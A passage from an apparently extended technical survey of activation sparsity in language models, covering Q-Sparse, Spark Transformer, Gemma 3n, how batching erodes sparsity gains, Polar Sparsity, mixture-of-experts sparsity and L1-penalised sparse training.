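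### Q-Sparse: passing gradients through the mask

The gradient problem follows from the chain rule. Let xᵢ be an activation and mᵢ its entry in the mask, which is 1 if the top-k rule keeps xᵢ and 0 if it drops it. The next matrix receives zᵢ = mᵢxᵢ, so

∂loss/∂xᵢ = mᵢ · ∂loss/∂zᵢ

and every dropped activation gets a gradient of zero. If a model drops half of the values before every matrix, the gradient also shrinks at each layer on its way back through the network, and little of it reaches the first layers.

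Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Sparse*, a project by Microsoft Research and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, used a "straight-through estimator" instead:

∂loss/∂xᵢ = ∂loss/∂zᵢ

The model computes its output with the zeros in place, but the gradient calculation ignores the mask. A dropped activation therefore still gets a gradient, which indicates whether letting it through would have lowered the loss. In a 300-million-parameter model with half the values dropped, this kept the gradients in the early layers from vanishing.

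Like TEAL, Q-Sparse masks the vector entering every matrix, so its sparsity figures count skipped weights, not inactive neurons. It also uses squared ReLU in the gate, which adds zeros. Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch on 50 billion tokens, and those with 40% sparsity matched the training loss of dense models of the same size. Removing the straight-through estimator or replacing top-k with ReLU made the loss clearly worse, and with ReLU, sparsity also fell during training.

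They also continued training Mistral-7B for 40 billion tokens and compared Q-Sparse with two forms of relufication. The scores are averages over five tasks.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Active parameters | Zeros entering V | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same further training | 7.0 billion | 0% | 64.6% |
| Relufication, two stages | 5.0 billion | 79% | 60.8% |
| dReLU | 5.4 billion | 86% | 61.0% |
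| Q-Sparse | 3.8 billion | 60% | 63.7% |
| Q-Sparse | 2.9 billion | 80% | 61.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to dReLU. The 5.4 billion figure includes almost no savings in G and U, although TurboSparse uses predictors to skip weights there too. TurboSparse also had almost four times as much training to recover. The dense row is still a good control, and skipping about 46% of the weights lowers the score by 0.9 points relative to it.

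Wang and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and sparsity S:

loss = E + A(S)/N^α, where A(S) = B + C·exp(β/(1 − S))

with E = 1.86, B = 0.01, C = 1.89, α = 0.10 and β = 0.05. The formula gives the best sparsity for a fixed number of active parameters, N(1 − S). If the tiny B is left out, the loss is lowest where 1/(1 − S) = α/β. With the rounded constants, that is 2, or 50% sparsity. Wang and colleagues report 45.58%, which means storing 1.84 times as many parameters as the model uses for each token. The benefit is modest. By the rounded constants, a dense model would match the sparse one with about a fifth more active parameters. For models whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1, the best sparsity was higher, at 61.25%.

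The exponential term also makes the gap to a dense model of the same size grow rapidly with sparsity. According to the formula, the gap is about 17 times as large at 90% sparsity as at 40%. Spark Transformer reaches 92% sparsity in its MLP layers, but it does so by switching off neurons, which the earlier studies also found easier than dropping entries from the input to every matrix.

Wang and colleagues give no speed measurements. They also tested Block Q-Sparse, a version for batches that applies top-k separately within each block of 32 values, a pattern GPUs handle better. After instruction fine-tuning, the dense Mistral-7B scored 66.8%. The ordinary Q-Sparse version scored 66.4% and the block version 65.9%, both with 4.3 billion active parameters.

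### How Spark Transformer chooses neurons

Q-Sparse needs no predictor, because it ranks values that the model already has. Ranking neurons takes extra computation, for which Deja Vu trained separate predictors. Spark Transformer, from Google, instead reserves part of the MLP's own input and weights for choosing the neurons. In the notation for gated MLPs, the layer computes

y = V (f(topₖ(Gx₁)) ⊙ Ux₂)

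where x₁ is the first r entries of the input x, and x₂ is the remaining d − r. You and colleagues built it into Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model with d = 2,304. For each token, an MLP layer then works as follows:

1. Split the input into its first 1,024 entries and its last 1,280.
2. Multiply the first part by G, which gives one score for each of the 13,824 neurons.
3. Keep about the 1,106 highest scores, or 8%, and set the others to zero.
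4. Apply the activation function GELU to the remaining scores. GELU turns zero into zero, so the other neurons stay off.
5. For the active neurons only, multiply the second part of the input by their rows of U, and multiply each result by the neuron's score after GELU.
6. Multiply the results by the matching columns of V and add them up.

Deja Vu's predictors can miss a neuron that the original model would have used. This cannot happen in Spark Transformer, because the score is one of the two factors multiplied to give the neuron's activation, so a zero score means a zero activation. The scores also add no parameters and need no separate training stage. The Spark Transformer paper compares the design to a mixture of experts in which every neuron is an expert and its row of G acts as the router.

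### Where the near fourfold saving comes from

G has rn weights, U has (d − r)n and V has dn, for a total of 2dn. Gemma-2's ordinary gated MLP has three full matrices and 9,216 neurons. Spark Transformer gives each neuron half as many input weights, so it fits 13,824 neurons into exactly the same number of parameters, 63.7 million per layer.

With k active neurons, the work per token is

rn + (d − r)k + dk

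If r is half of d and s is the sparsity, dividing the full cost by this gives a saving factor of 4/(4 − 3s). As s approaches 1, this factor approaches 4, compared with 3 for an ordinary gated MLP, because G holds a quarter of the weights instead of a third. At 92% sparsity, the factor is 3.2 for the split layer and would be 2.6 for an ordinary gated MLP.

The actual model does slightly better because r is 1,024, a little less than half of 2,304:

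| Matrix | Multiply-adds, dense | Multiply-adds, 8% active |
|---|---|---|
| G | 14.2 million | 14.2 million |
| U | 17.7 million | 1.4 million |
| V | 31.9 million | 2.5 million |
| Total | 63.7 million | 18.1 million |

This is a factor of 3.5. The Spark Transformer paper gives both a factor of 3.2, from the formula with r set to half of d, and a 72% reduction, which matches 3.5.

A smaller r would reduce computation further, since G accounts for 78% of what remains. But in test runs about 5% as long as full training, r = 1,024 gave the best quality. Quality hardly changed when 5% to 10% of neurons were active, but it dropped at 3%.

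The split also improved quality, which You and colleagues found surprising. When they applied top-k to Gemma-2's ordinary gated MLP and attention without splitting the input, the training loss was notably higher, and the gap to the dense model was still growing after 80,000 of 500,000 steps. The split layer's extra width may partly explain the difference. With 8% of neurons active, it has 1,106 active neurons, compared with 737 in an ordinary layer of 9,216.

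### Statistical top-k

To avoid sorting the scores, You and colleagues estimate where the cut-off should be. If the scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine how many lie above any given value. The threshold for keeping k of n scores is

θ = mean + standard deviation × Q(1 − k/n)

where Q is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. For the top 5%, Q(0.95) = 1.645, and for the top 8%, Q(0.92) = 1.405. If the scores for a token have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold for the top 5% is −0.5 + 1.645 × 2 = 2.79.

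The method then applies soft thresholding, which subtracts θ from every score and sets negative results to zero. A score of 4 becomes 1.21, and a score of 2.5 becomes 0.

It even works on the eight values from the first section, 2.4, −0.2, 0.9, −1.6, 0.1, 0.6, −0.4 and 1.3. Their mean is 0.39 and their standard deviation is 1.21. Keeping three of eight requires Q(0.625) = 0.319, so the threshold is 0.39 + 0.319 × 1.21 = 0.77. Three values exceed it, 2.4, 0.9 and 1.3, the same three that exact top-k keeps. Soft thresholding then reduces them to 1.63, 0.13 and 0.53.

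Computing a mean and a standard deviation takes a few simple operations per score, much like the normalization steps already in a transformer. The Spark Transformer paper reports only a very small slowdown in training. If a layer is too large for one chip, the chips only need to exchange their means and variances.

This threshold adapts to each token, unlike the fixed cut-offs of CATS and TEAL. Soft thresholding also avoids a sudden jump in the output. If a score rises from 2.78 to 2.80, an ordinary cut-off of 2.79 changes the output from 0 to 2.80, while soft thresholding at 2.79 changes it from 0 to 0.01. This continuity suits training by gradient descent, and You and colleagues found that it improved quality.

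Spark Transformer trains with ordinary gradients, whereas Q-Sparse uses a straight-through estimator. When a neuron is dropped for a token, the only gradient it gets from that token is a slight one through the mean and standard deviation, which its score affects. It can still learn from tokens that activate it.

### When the scores are not normally distributed

If the scores don't follow a normal distribution, the threshold lets through the wrong number of neurons. The size of the error depends on the shape of the distribution, and it can be calculated for a few standard ones:

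| Distribution of scores | Share kept, target 5% | Share kept, target 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Laplace (sharp peak, long tails) | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| Uniform | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Exponential, long tail of high scores | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Exponential, long tail of low scores | 0% | 0% |
| Any distribution, at most | 27% | 34% |

Most of these errors are harmless. The layer does somewhat more or less computation than planned, and its weights have adapted to this because the model was trained with the same rule. The exception is a long tail of low scores, which can leave every score below the threshold, so that the layer outputs nothing.

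At the start of training, the weights are random and the scores are close to normally distributed, but nothing guarantees that they stay that way. The Spark Transformer paper therefore plots the trained model's scores at four depths and two positions in a text, and a normal curve fits them closely. The share of active neurons stayed near 8% in all 26 layers until the end of training and was similar when the model generated text.

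The error in the count of active neurons provably shrinks as layers get wider, provided the scores are normally distributed. But the guarantee is loose. For a layer of 13,824 neurons, it only places the share of active neurons within about 24 percentage points of the target, with 95% confidence, so the measurements are better evidence that the method works.

### The Gemma-2 2B experiment

Spark Transformer (You et al.) used the same training procedure and data as Gemma-2 2B, which Google trained on 2 trillion tokens. Spark Transformer also makes attention sparse in a similar way. Each attention head uses half of its 256 dimensions to score the earlier tokens, then attends to at most the 256 of them with the highest scores.

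On the benchmarks Google used for Gemma-2, Spark Transformer's average score was 0.9% below the dense model's, which the Spark Transformer paper calls nearly neutral. Spark Transformer is therefore much sparser than the thresholded models at a similar loss, but the evidence comes from a single 2-billion-parameter model. The design also differs too much from a standard gated MLP for developers to convert an existing model, so they have to pretrain from scratch.

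The speed measurements used modified versions of two inference programs, Google's gemma.cpp on CPUs and llama.cpp on an Nvidia T4, a low-end data-centre GPU. The decoding tests handled one request at a time.

| Hardware | Stage | Speedup | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-core CPU | Prefill, 4,096-token prompt | 1.86x | Gemma-2 |
| 4-core CPU | Decode, 4,096-token prompt | 1.64x | Gemma-2 |
| 16-core CPU | Decode, various prompt lengths | 1.35x to 1.79x | Spark Transformer without sparse code |
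| T4 GPU | Decode, various prompt lengths | 1.25x to 1.40x | Spark Transformer without sparse code |

The best-known speedups, 1.79x and 1.40x, are relative to running the same model without skipping the zeros. The drop from Gemma-2's 141 milliseconds per token to 86 is closer to what a user would gain by switching models.

### How much of the gain comes from the MLP

You and colleagues put the overall reduction in operations at 2.5 times for a context of about 8,000 tokens. Their formulas show how it divides between the parts of a transformer block:

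| Part of one block | Multiply-adds, dense | Multiply-adds, Spark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 63.7 million | 18.1 million | 3.5x |
| Attention over earlier tokens | 37.7 million | 10.3 million | 3.7x |
| Attention's weight matrices | 21.2 million | 21.2 million | 1.0x |
| Total | 122.7 million | 49.7 million | 2.5x |

The MLP accounts for 62% of the reduction in computation. Making only the MLP sparse would reduce the total by a factor of 1.6, and making only attention sparse would reduce it by a factor of 1.3. The MLP's real share is probably higher, because half of Gemma-2's attention layers attend to at most 4,096 tokens. The count also excludes the embedding layers, whose computation sparsity does not reduce, so the reduction for the complete model is somewhat less than a factor of 2.5.

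The split between attention and MLP savings depends on the length of the text. At 256 tokens, sparse attention saves nothing because it would keep all 256, so the whole reduction of about 2.1 times comes from the MLP. In the CPU timings, too, the MLP contributed most of the speedup for short prompts and attention contributed most for long ones.

Sparse attention and the sparse MLP also affect quality differently. In the first 80,000 steps, sparse attention alone gave a slightly lower training loss than Gemma-2, and adding the sparse MLP raised it to slightly above Gemma-2's. The 0.9% average quality loss may therefore understate the effect of the sparse MLP alone.

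You et al. also pretrained versions of Gemma-2 with ReLU, squared ReLU, and top-k before GELU. ReLU and top-k raised the training loss considerably, and squared ReLU did not save enough operations. Spark Transformer's sparse MLP had a lower loss and saved more operations than any of these alternatives. Because full training is expensive, all models in this comparison were trained for only one sixth of the full run. This might understate the disadvantage of plain top-k, whose gap in loss was still widening, and it cannot show how the two ReLU versions would have performed after full training.

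The poor result for ReLU conflicts with that of Mirzadeh and colleagues, who found almost no difference between activation functions. According to the Spark Transformer paper, more careful tuning could close much of the gap for ReLU but would probably reduce sparsity. The paper also lists an earlier method, HiRE, which had about the same quality loss (0.8%) but cut MLP operations by 60%, compared with 72% for Spark Transformer. The quality losses were measured on different sets of benchmarks, so a difference of 0.1 points between them is not meaningful.

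### What Gemma 3n shipped

Google used part of this design in Gemma 3n, an open model for phones and other small devices released in 2025. Hugging Face's documentation page for the model, *Gemma3n*, lists the sparsity of each layer. The larger version, E4B, has 95% sparsity in its first ten layers and none in the other 25. The smaller version, E2B, has 30 layers, and its first ten are also 95% sparse.

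Gemma 3n selects activations with statistical top-k. A copy of llama.cpp's conversion script on GitLink uses the inverse normal distribution to convert each layer's sparsity into a number of standard deviations, so 0.95 becomes 1.645. llama.cpp then adds that many standard deviations to the mean to get the threshold and applies soft thresholding, as in Spark Transformer. Gemma 3n's gate uses the whole input vector, as in an ordinary gated MLP, whereas Spark Transformer splits the input.

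| | Spark Transformer | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with a sparse MLP | All 26 | First 10 of 35 |
| Sparsity in those layers | 92% | 95% |
| Input entries used by the gate | 1,024 of 2,304 | All 2,048 |
| Neurons per layer | 13,824 | 16,384 |
| Active neurons per token | About 1,106 | About 819 |
| Largest saving in a sparse MLP | 3.5x | 2.7x |

Hugging Face's documentation lists activation sparsity among Gemma 3n's new features but does not explain its purpose or why only ten layers have it. Google's developer guide, *Introducing Gemma 3n*, attributes the model's efficiency to other features. Per-layer embeddings let E2B run with only about 2 billion parameters loaded on the accelerator, and sharing attention data between layers makes prefill twice as fast as in Gemma 3 4B.

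Sparsity may do the least harm in early layers. In OPT-66B, some early layers had more than 70% dead neurons, and Deja Vu's predictors were most accurate in the early layers. This is a guess based on older models, and Spark Transformer used the same sparsity in every layer.

The zeros do not make Gemma 3n faster in llama.cpp. In a May 2026 copy of the code, the program multiplies the input by all of G and all of U, sets 95% of the gate values to zero, and then multiplies by all of V. It reads every weight and does extra work to compute the threshold. *Spark Transformer* used its own sparse routines for llama.cpp in its T4 tests, but the Gemma 3n code doesn't use any. NimbleEdge, a company that develops sparse inference software, writes in PyTorch's *Beyond Quantization* that most implementations try individual techniques in isolation and that nobody has yet combined them systematically. NimbleEdge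 has an interest in making this claim because it is building a product to fill that gap, but the llama.cpp code supports the claim.

Even with the right code, the gain would be small. Sparsity could cut the work in an MLP layer by a factor of 2.7, but with only ten of the 35 equally wide layers sparse, total MLP work would fall by just 18%. If the MLP layers took two thirds of the decode time, the whole model would run about 1.14 times as fast. The next generation of Gemini Nano, Google's model for Android phones and Chrome, may also have these sparse layers. Google's *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* says it uses the same architecture as Gemma 3n, though its sparsity settings may differ.

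## Why serving many requests together removes much of the gain

Most of the speedups so far are for one request at a time. Lomeli and colleagues, for example, state that they do not batch inputs. A commercial server usually decodes many requests together so that they share the weight reads. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that going from 1 request to 64 with Llama-3.1-8B on an A100 raised total output from 59 to 1,285 tokens per second (a factor of 22), while the time per token for each user rose from 17 to 50 milliseconds. An operator of a busy server would not give that up for a single-user speedup of 1.5 or 2, so sparsity has to add speed on top of batching.

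Batching reduces the speedup from sparsity in two ways. Different tokens activate different neurons, so the GPU has to read more of the weights as the batch grows. In large batches, arithmetic also takes longer than reading the weights, and GPUs do dense arithmetic more efficiently than sparse arithmetic.

### The union of active neurons

For a batch of tokens, the GPU has to read the weights of every neuron that at least one token activates. This set is the union of the tokens' active neurons. Suppose each token activates a share a of the neurons, independently of the other tokens, and all neurons are equally likely to be active. A given neuron is then inactive for all B tokens with probability (1 − a)^B, so

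union = 1 − (1 − a)^B

The table gives the union for several batch sizes.

| Active per token | B = 1 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 16 | B = 32 | B = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 47% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a gated MLP that computes its full gate, sparsity reduces weight reads by a factor of 3/(1 + 2u), where u is the fraction of neurons active for at least one token in the batch. If tokens activate neurons independently, this factor at 90% sparsity is 2.5 for one token, 1.8 for four, 1.4 for eight and 1.02 for 32. At 50% sparsity, it falls from 1.5 for one token to 1.04 for four.

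The same problem affects prefill, because the tokens of a prompt form a batch even with only one user. *SVDP* (2026) notes that many methods, including TEAL, do not try to speed up prefill.

### Why real tokens overlap more than the formula predicts

Some neurons are active far more often than others, which makes the union smaller. The busy neurons enter the union within a few tokens, and later tokens mostly activate them again. In PowerInfer's measurements of OPT-30B, about 3% of the neurons were active per token, and 17% of the neurons produced 80% of the activations. A neuron in the busy group was therefore active for about 14% of tokens on average, and a neuron outside it for about 0.7%. If activity is equal within each group, a batch of 32 needs 34% of the neurons, compared with 62% under the simple formula.

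Tokens also share active neurons because they come from similar text. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured the share of neurons that a ReLU model had not yet used after generating t tokens. If tokens were independent, this share would be s^t, where s is the sparsity. The measured share was higher, which means the tokens had more active neurons in common than independent tokens would. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) tested models with about a billion parameters and found that, in layers with 7% of neurons active, about 30% of the active neurons had also been active for the tokens just before. Chance would give 7% if only one earlier token counts. Both results are for consecutive tokens of one text, but a server's batch contains tokens from different users' requests, which probably have less in common.

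Liu and colleagues looked at batches of separate inputs in OPT-175B. They were surprised that the number of neurons active for at least one input did not grow linearly with batch size, and suggested that a few neurons account for much of the activity. That number would level off even if all neurons were equally active, so the finding supports their explanation less than it seems to. They also proposed batching similar requests together. A later system, Herd, tried this with batches of up to four, but a live server would have to find requests that activate similar sets of neurons as they arrive.

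Overlap makes little difference for a thresholded model. Lee and colleagues applied TEAL to Llama-3.1-8B and decoded 64 Wikipedia texts in groups of different sizes. With TEAL, the union is the share of weights that at least one text in the group needs.

| Batch size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured union | 52% | 75% | 92% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Formula, starting from 52% | 52% | 77% | 95% | 99.7% | 100% |

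With four requests, the GPU could skip 8% of the weights instead of the 5% the formula predicts. With eight, it could skip only 1.5%.

### When arithmetic becomes the limit

A GPU's specifications determine the batch size above which arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. Single-user decode performs about one operation per byte read, so a batch of B tokens performs about B operations per byte. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, a specification page for a recent data-centre GPU, lists a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second and a peak of 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is 281 operations per byte, so the crossover is at about 281 tokens. For the older A100, it is at about 156 tokens.

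Lowering the precision of both the weights and the arithmetic does not change the crossover point, because the B200's peak arithmetic speed doubles each time the numbers halve in size. Storing the weights in 4 bits but calculating in 16 lowers the crossover to about 70 tokens, because the GPU reads a quarter as many bytes for the same arithmetic. Real programs reach neither peak arithmetic speed nor peak memory bandwidth, so these are rough estimates.

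The GPU must read the weights of every neuron that any request in the batch activates, so larger batches save less. At 90% sparsity, a batch of 32 already uses nearly every neuron, so most of the savings are gone even though the GPU still spends most of its time reading weights.

In principle, sparsity could still save arithmetic in a large batch. At 90% sparsity, each token needs only a tenth of the multiplications in U and V, regardless of the other tokens. But a GPU's matrix units multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and they can skip a block only if everything in it is zero. If activations were independent and 95% of them were zero, a block covering 8 tokens and 8 neurons would be entirely zero only 4% of the time. Treating each token separately avoids the useless multiplications but gives up the speed of the matrix units. Cetin and colleagues, from Sakana AI and Nvidia, have written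 GPU code for batches that is designed to avoid this tradeoff.

Another option is to make all requests in a batch use the same neurons. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (Kim, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) scores each neuron for every request, ranks the neurons by their highest score from any request, and keeps the top ones. It updates the selection about every 20 tokens. The GPU can then multiply by smaller dense matrices, which saves arithmetic as well as memory reads. On an H100 with four requests, skipping about half of the weights made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 1.40 times as fast and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 1.29 times as fast. However, sharing neurons lowers quality, because a neuron that matters to only one request may be dropped. Accuracy on reasoning tasks fell well below that of the dense models.

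### Why attention matters more in large batches

Batching also reduces the MLP's share of the total work. A model stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token in every attention layer, in what is called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Requests in a batch share the model's weights, but each has its own cache, so cache reads grow with the number of requests.

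According to Lee and colleagues, one transformer block of Llama-3.1-8B has 436 megabytes of weights, and its cache takes 4,096 bytes per token. With a context of 4,096 tokens, the cache for one request is about 17 megabytes, or 4% of the size of the weights. The caches for 64 such requests total about 1,070 megabytes, almost 2.5 times the size of the weights.

Lee and colleagues also calculated when skipping cache entries saves more memory traffic than skipping weights. They compared TEAL at 50% sparsity with a method that skips 70% of the cache. For a single request, the cache method saves more only once the context exceeds about 73,000 tokens. That threshold falls to 19,000 tokens with two requests, 3,000 with four and fewer than 300 with eight.

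### Polar Sparsity on OPT

In *Polar Sparsity*, Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) built a system around this shift from MLP to attention. They first measured the union in OPT and in converted Llama-2 models, using random Wikipedia samples.

In OPT-66B, the early layers stayed sparse even in large batches, while the union of active neurons grew much faster in the later layers. A token activated less than 1% of the neurons in the early layers on average, so the formula gives a union of at most 47% for 64 tokens. The other OPT models showed the same pattern.

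Shrestha and colleagues also simulated a batch of 10,000 samples, in which nearly every neuron in the early layers was active for at least one sample. They conclude that the inactive neurons in those layers are not dead. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that more than 70% of neurons were dead in some early layers of OPT-66B. Shrestha and colleagues do not name the OPT model they used for the simulation, so it may have been a smaller one.

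For OPT, the system selects neurons for each request with a predictor like Deja Vu's, which Shrestha and colleagues call a router. It then merges the selections into one list for the batch, and the GPU reads only the weights of the neurons on that list. Shrestha and colleagues set the number of neurons selected in each layer just high enough to catch 99% of the active ones. A single number for all layers would select too many neurons in OPT's early layers or too few in its late ones.

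The system also skips attention heads, using a second router to pick the most important ones for each request. Every request has its own cache, so the GPU can use different heads for different requests without forming a union. The model still computes keys and values for all heads, so the cache is complete if a later token uses a head that an earlier one skipped.

At a batch size of 64, skipping attention heads saved much more time than skipping MLP neurons. With half of the heads active, an attention layer of OPT-66B took about 1.4 milliseconds less, including the router's time. Sparsity in the MLP saved only about 0.21 milliseconds under similar conditions. The MLP router takes about four times as long as the attention router, and when many neurons are active, the router and the sparse MLP together can take longer than the dense MLP.

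### Why Shrestha and colleagues left Llama's MLPs dense

Shrestha and colleagues left Llama's MLP layers dense. They tested two versions of Llama-2-7B, one converted with plain ReLU and one with ProSparse. In both, the union of active neurons grew quickly with batch size. The ReLU version showed no clear pattern across layers, while the ProSparse version was sparser in the deeper layers but varied a lot.

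Shrestha and colleagues suggest that these models had too little further training to develop stable patterns like OPT's. The formula offers a simpler explanation for much of the difference, since OPT's early layers start from a much lower level of activity. Earlier measurements put a ReLU version of Llama-2-7B at 67% sparsity, which would give a union of 96% with eight requests. At ProSparse's 89%, the union would be 61% with eight requests and 98% with 32.

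The table shows the highest throughput gain for each model and the share of attention heads it kept. Llama-3.1-70B stores one cache for each group of heads, so the system has to keep or skip whole groups.

| Model | Sparse parts | Heads or groups kept | Average accuracy, dense | Average accuracy, sparse | Highest throughput gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | MLP and attention | 50% | 53.1% | 52.4% | 1.83x |
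| OPT-66B | MLP and attention | 30% | 57.0% | 56.0% | 2.2x |
| Llama-2-7B | Attention | 50% | 60.8% | 59.4% | 1.85x |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attention | 62.5% | 72.4% | 71.2% | 1.51x |

The speedup for OPT-66B rose from 1.66x with one request to 2.2x with 64, whereas the speedup from MLP sparsity alone shrinks as more requests are served together. Shrestha and colleagues also ran OPT with a version of Deja Vu adapted to batches, and their own system was up to twice as fast as that version at large batch sizes. If the twofold difference and the 2.2x speedup occurred at the same batch size, the Deja Vu version was only about 10% faster than the dense model.

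The tests used texts of 1,920 tokens for OPT, 3,968 for Llama-2 and 8,192 for Llama-3.1. Skipping heads would save less with short texts. Shrestha and colleagues say accuracy fell by no more than 1%, which slightly understates the loss for the Llama models. Llama-2-7B's drop on MMLU, from 41.8% to 35.6%, was larger than its average drop.

### Why experts see smaller batches

Batching reduces MLP sparsity less in a mixture of experts than in a dense model, because the router divides the batch among the experts. If a model has E experts and sends each token to k of them, a batch of B tokens gives each expert an average of Bk/E tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts and uses 8 per token, so with 128 requests the average expert receives only 4 tokens. If each token activates 6% of an expert's neurons, the 4 tokens together activate 22% of them. A dense MLP with the same sparsity would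 need almost all of its neurons for 128 tokens.

In *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution*, Park, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight released models with 1 to 400 billion parameters. They ranked the neurons in each expert by the gate's output and switched off the weakest, without retraining. The sparsity limit in the table is the highest level at which a model kept 95% of its average score on five multiple-choice tests.

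| Model | Experts | Used per token | Average tokens per expert, 128 requests | Sparsity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-1B-A400M | 32 | 8 | 32 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 4 | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 256 | 8 | 4 | 87.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 128 | 1 | 1 | 90.8% |

Of the eight models, Granite had the lowest limit and Maverick had the highest. These limits are based on a 5% loss, so they are not comparable with the critical sparsities of Szatkowski and colleagues, who allowed only 1%.

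Some models also have a shared expert, which processes every token. Switching off its neurons did more harm than switching off the same number in the other experts. When Park and colleagues left the shared expert intact, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B stayed within the 5% limit with less than 2% of the neurons active in the experts chosen by the router.

Some neurons in an expert can be active much more often than others, which further reduces the number of different neurons a batch needs. At 95% sparsity, 284 of the 512 neurons in one expert of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B were never active on a sample of Wikipedia text, so no batch from that sample could need more than 45% of the expert's neurons.

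### Speed in vLLM

Park and colleagues added their method to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Like CATS, the method computes the full gate before thresholding it, so the threefold limit for gated MLPs applies. It then collects the weights in U and V for each token's active neurons.

The layers containing the experts ran up to 2.5 times as fast as in ordinary vLLM, with the best results at batch sizes of 16 to 128. In smaller batches, fixed overhead such as starting each GPU operation took up much of the time. In larger batches, the dense version made better use of the matrix units. The sparse code also reads weights separately for each token, so it can read the same neuron's weights twice when two tokens activate it. At 94% sparsity, 17 tokens per expert would require as many reads as the dense version, unless the GPU still has the weights in its cache. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B,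 that corresponds to a batch of about 530.

The 2.5x result was for the larger Qwen model on an RTX 4090, which has much less memory bandwidth than data-centre GPUs. The highest speedups were 2.0x on Nvidia's H200 and 1.8x on AMD's MI355X. Sparsity also had to be high to give any speedup. On the MI355X with 128 requests, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's expert layer was 8% slower than the dense version at a sparsity target of 60% and 1.55 times as fast at 85%. At 85%, average accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 70.9% for the dense model.

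For the complete model at the same 85% target, the speedup was at most 1.2x on the H200 and 1.1x on the MI355X. The expert layers took only about 45% of the total time, so even a 1.8x speedup there would make the whole model only 1.25x as fast. Park and colleagues' version of vLLM switches back to the dense code when a batch is too large for the sparse code to help. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, the speedup on the H200 fell from 1.20x for up to 16 requests to 1.13x for 512. On the MI355X, it fell from 1.09x to nothing.

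## Sakana AI and NVIDIA: sparse training and GPU code for batches

Park and colleagues' sparse code stops helping when batches are large. In March 2026, Cetin and colleagues at Nvidia and the Japanese company Sakana AI published GPU code for batches of thousands of tokens. It can speed up both training and inference, but only if almost all neurons are inactive, so they trained models far sparser than the ones described so far.

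### Training with an L1 penalty from the start

The models have standard gated MLPs with ReLU in the gate, and training includes a mild L1 penalty from the first step. Lomeli and colleagues adjust the penalty's weight, λ, to reach a target sparsity, whereas Cetin and colleagues fix λ in advance and accept the resulting sparsity.

The researchers tried eight values of the penalty weight λ on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 5,632 neurons per layer. Each training run used about 30 billion tokens of web text. Without a penalty, the average token activated 911 neurons per layer, or 16%, which fits the earlier finding that ReLU models become sparse without one. At the recommended λ of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the average was 29, or 0.5%. At the highest value, 10⁻⁴, the average was below one, though a small share of tokens still activated several hundred neurons.

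Quality began to fall when fewer than about 0.5% of neurons were active, so the recommended setting is right at that threshold. Cetin and colleagues report essentially no loss in task accuracy up to λ = 3 × 10⁻⁵, but their comparison of gated and plain MLPs shows mean accuracy falling from 46.4% to 44.8% at that value.

The table compares versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is the mean over seven tasks, and speed is in input tokens per millisecond. The next subsection explains the last two rows.

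| Version | λ | Active neurons | NLL | Accuracy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0 | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% | 116.5 |
| ReLU | 0 | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% | 117.1 |
| ReLU, penalty from the start | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% | 138.0 |
| Same, dead neurons revived | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% | 139.4 |
| ReLU, penalty added later | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% | 119.3 |

At the recommended setting, accuracy hardly changed, but NLL rose by 1.9%, equivalent to a 4.3% rise in perplexity. Cetin and colleagues call this negligible. Some other studies allow only a 1% rise in perplexity, and model casting at 89% sparsity raised NLL by only 0.68%, though the cast model kept about 20 times as large a share of its neurons active.

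The comparison with a ReLU baseline also leaves out what a developer gives up by not using SiLU. The NLLs of the dense SiLU and ReLU models differ by 0.015. Cetin and colleagues consider them equivalent, but the gap is much larger than the 0.002 by which Meta's 0.81-billion-parameter models varied with random initialization. Compared with the dense SiLU model, the sparse model is 18% faster, scores 0.9 points lower and has 5.9% higher perplexity.

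### Dead neurons

At the recommended setting, more than 30% of the neurons were dead on average, meaning they stayed inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens. Dead neurons account for little of the sparsity, because even if 30% of the neurons are dead, 29 active neurons are only 0.7% of the rest.

Lomeli and colleagues mention permanently dead neurons as a risk of pretraining with ReLU, which is one argument for converting a SiLU model instead. Cetin and colleagues tested two remedies. The first acts after every training step on neurons whose gate input is always negative. It replaces their gate weights with a mixture of 90% of the old weights and 10% fresh random noise:

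new weights = 0.9 × old weights + 0.1 × noise

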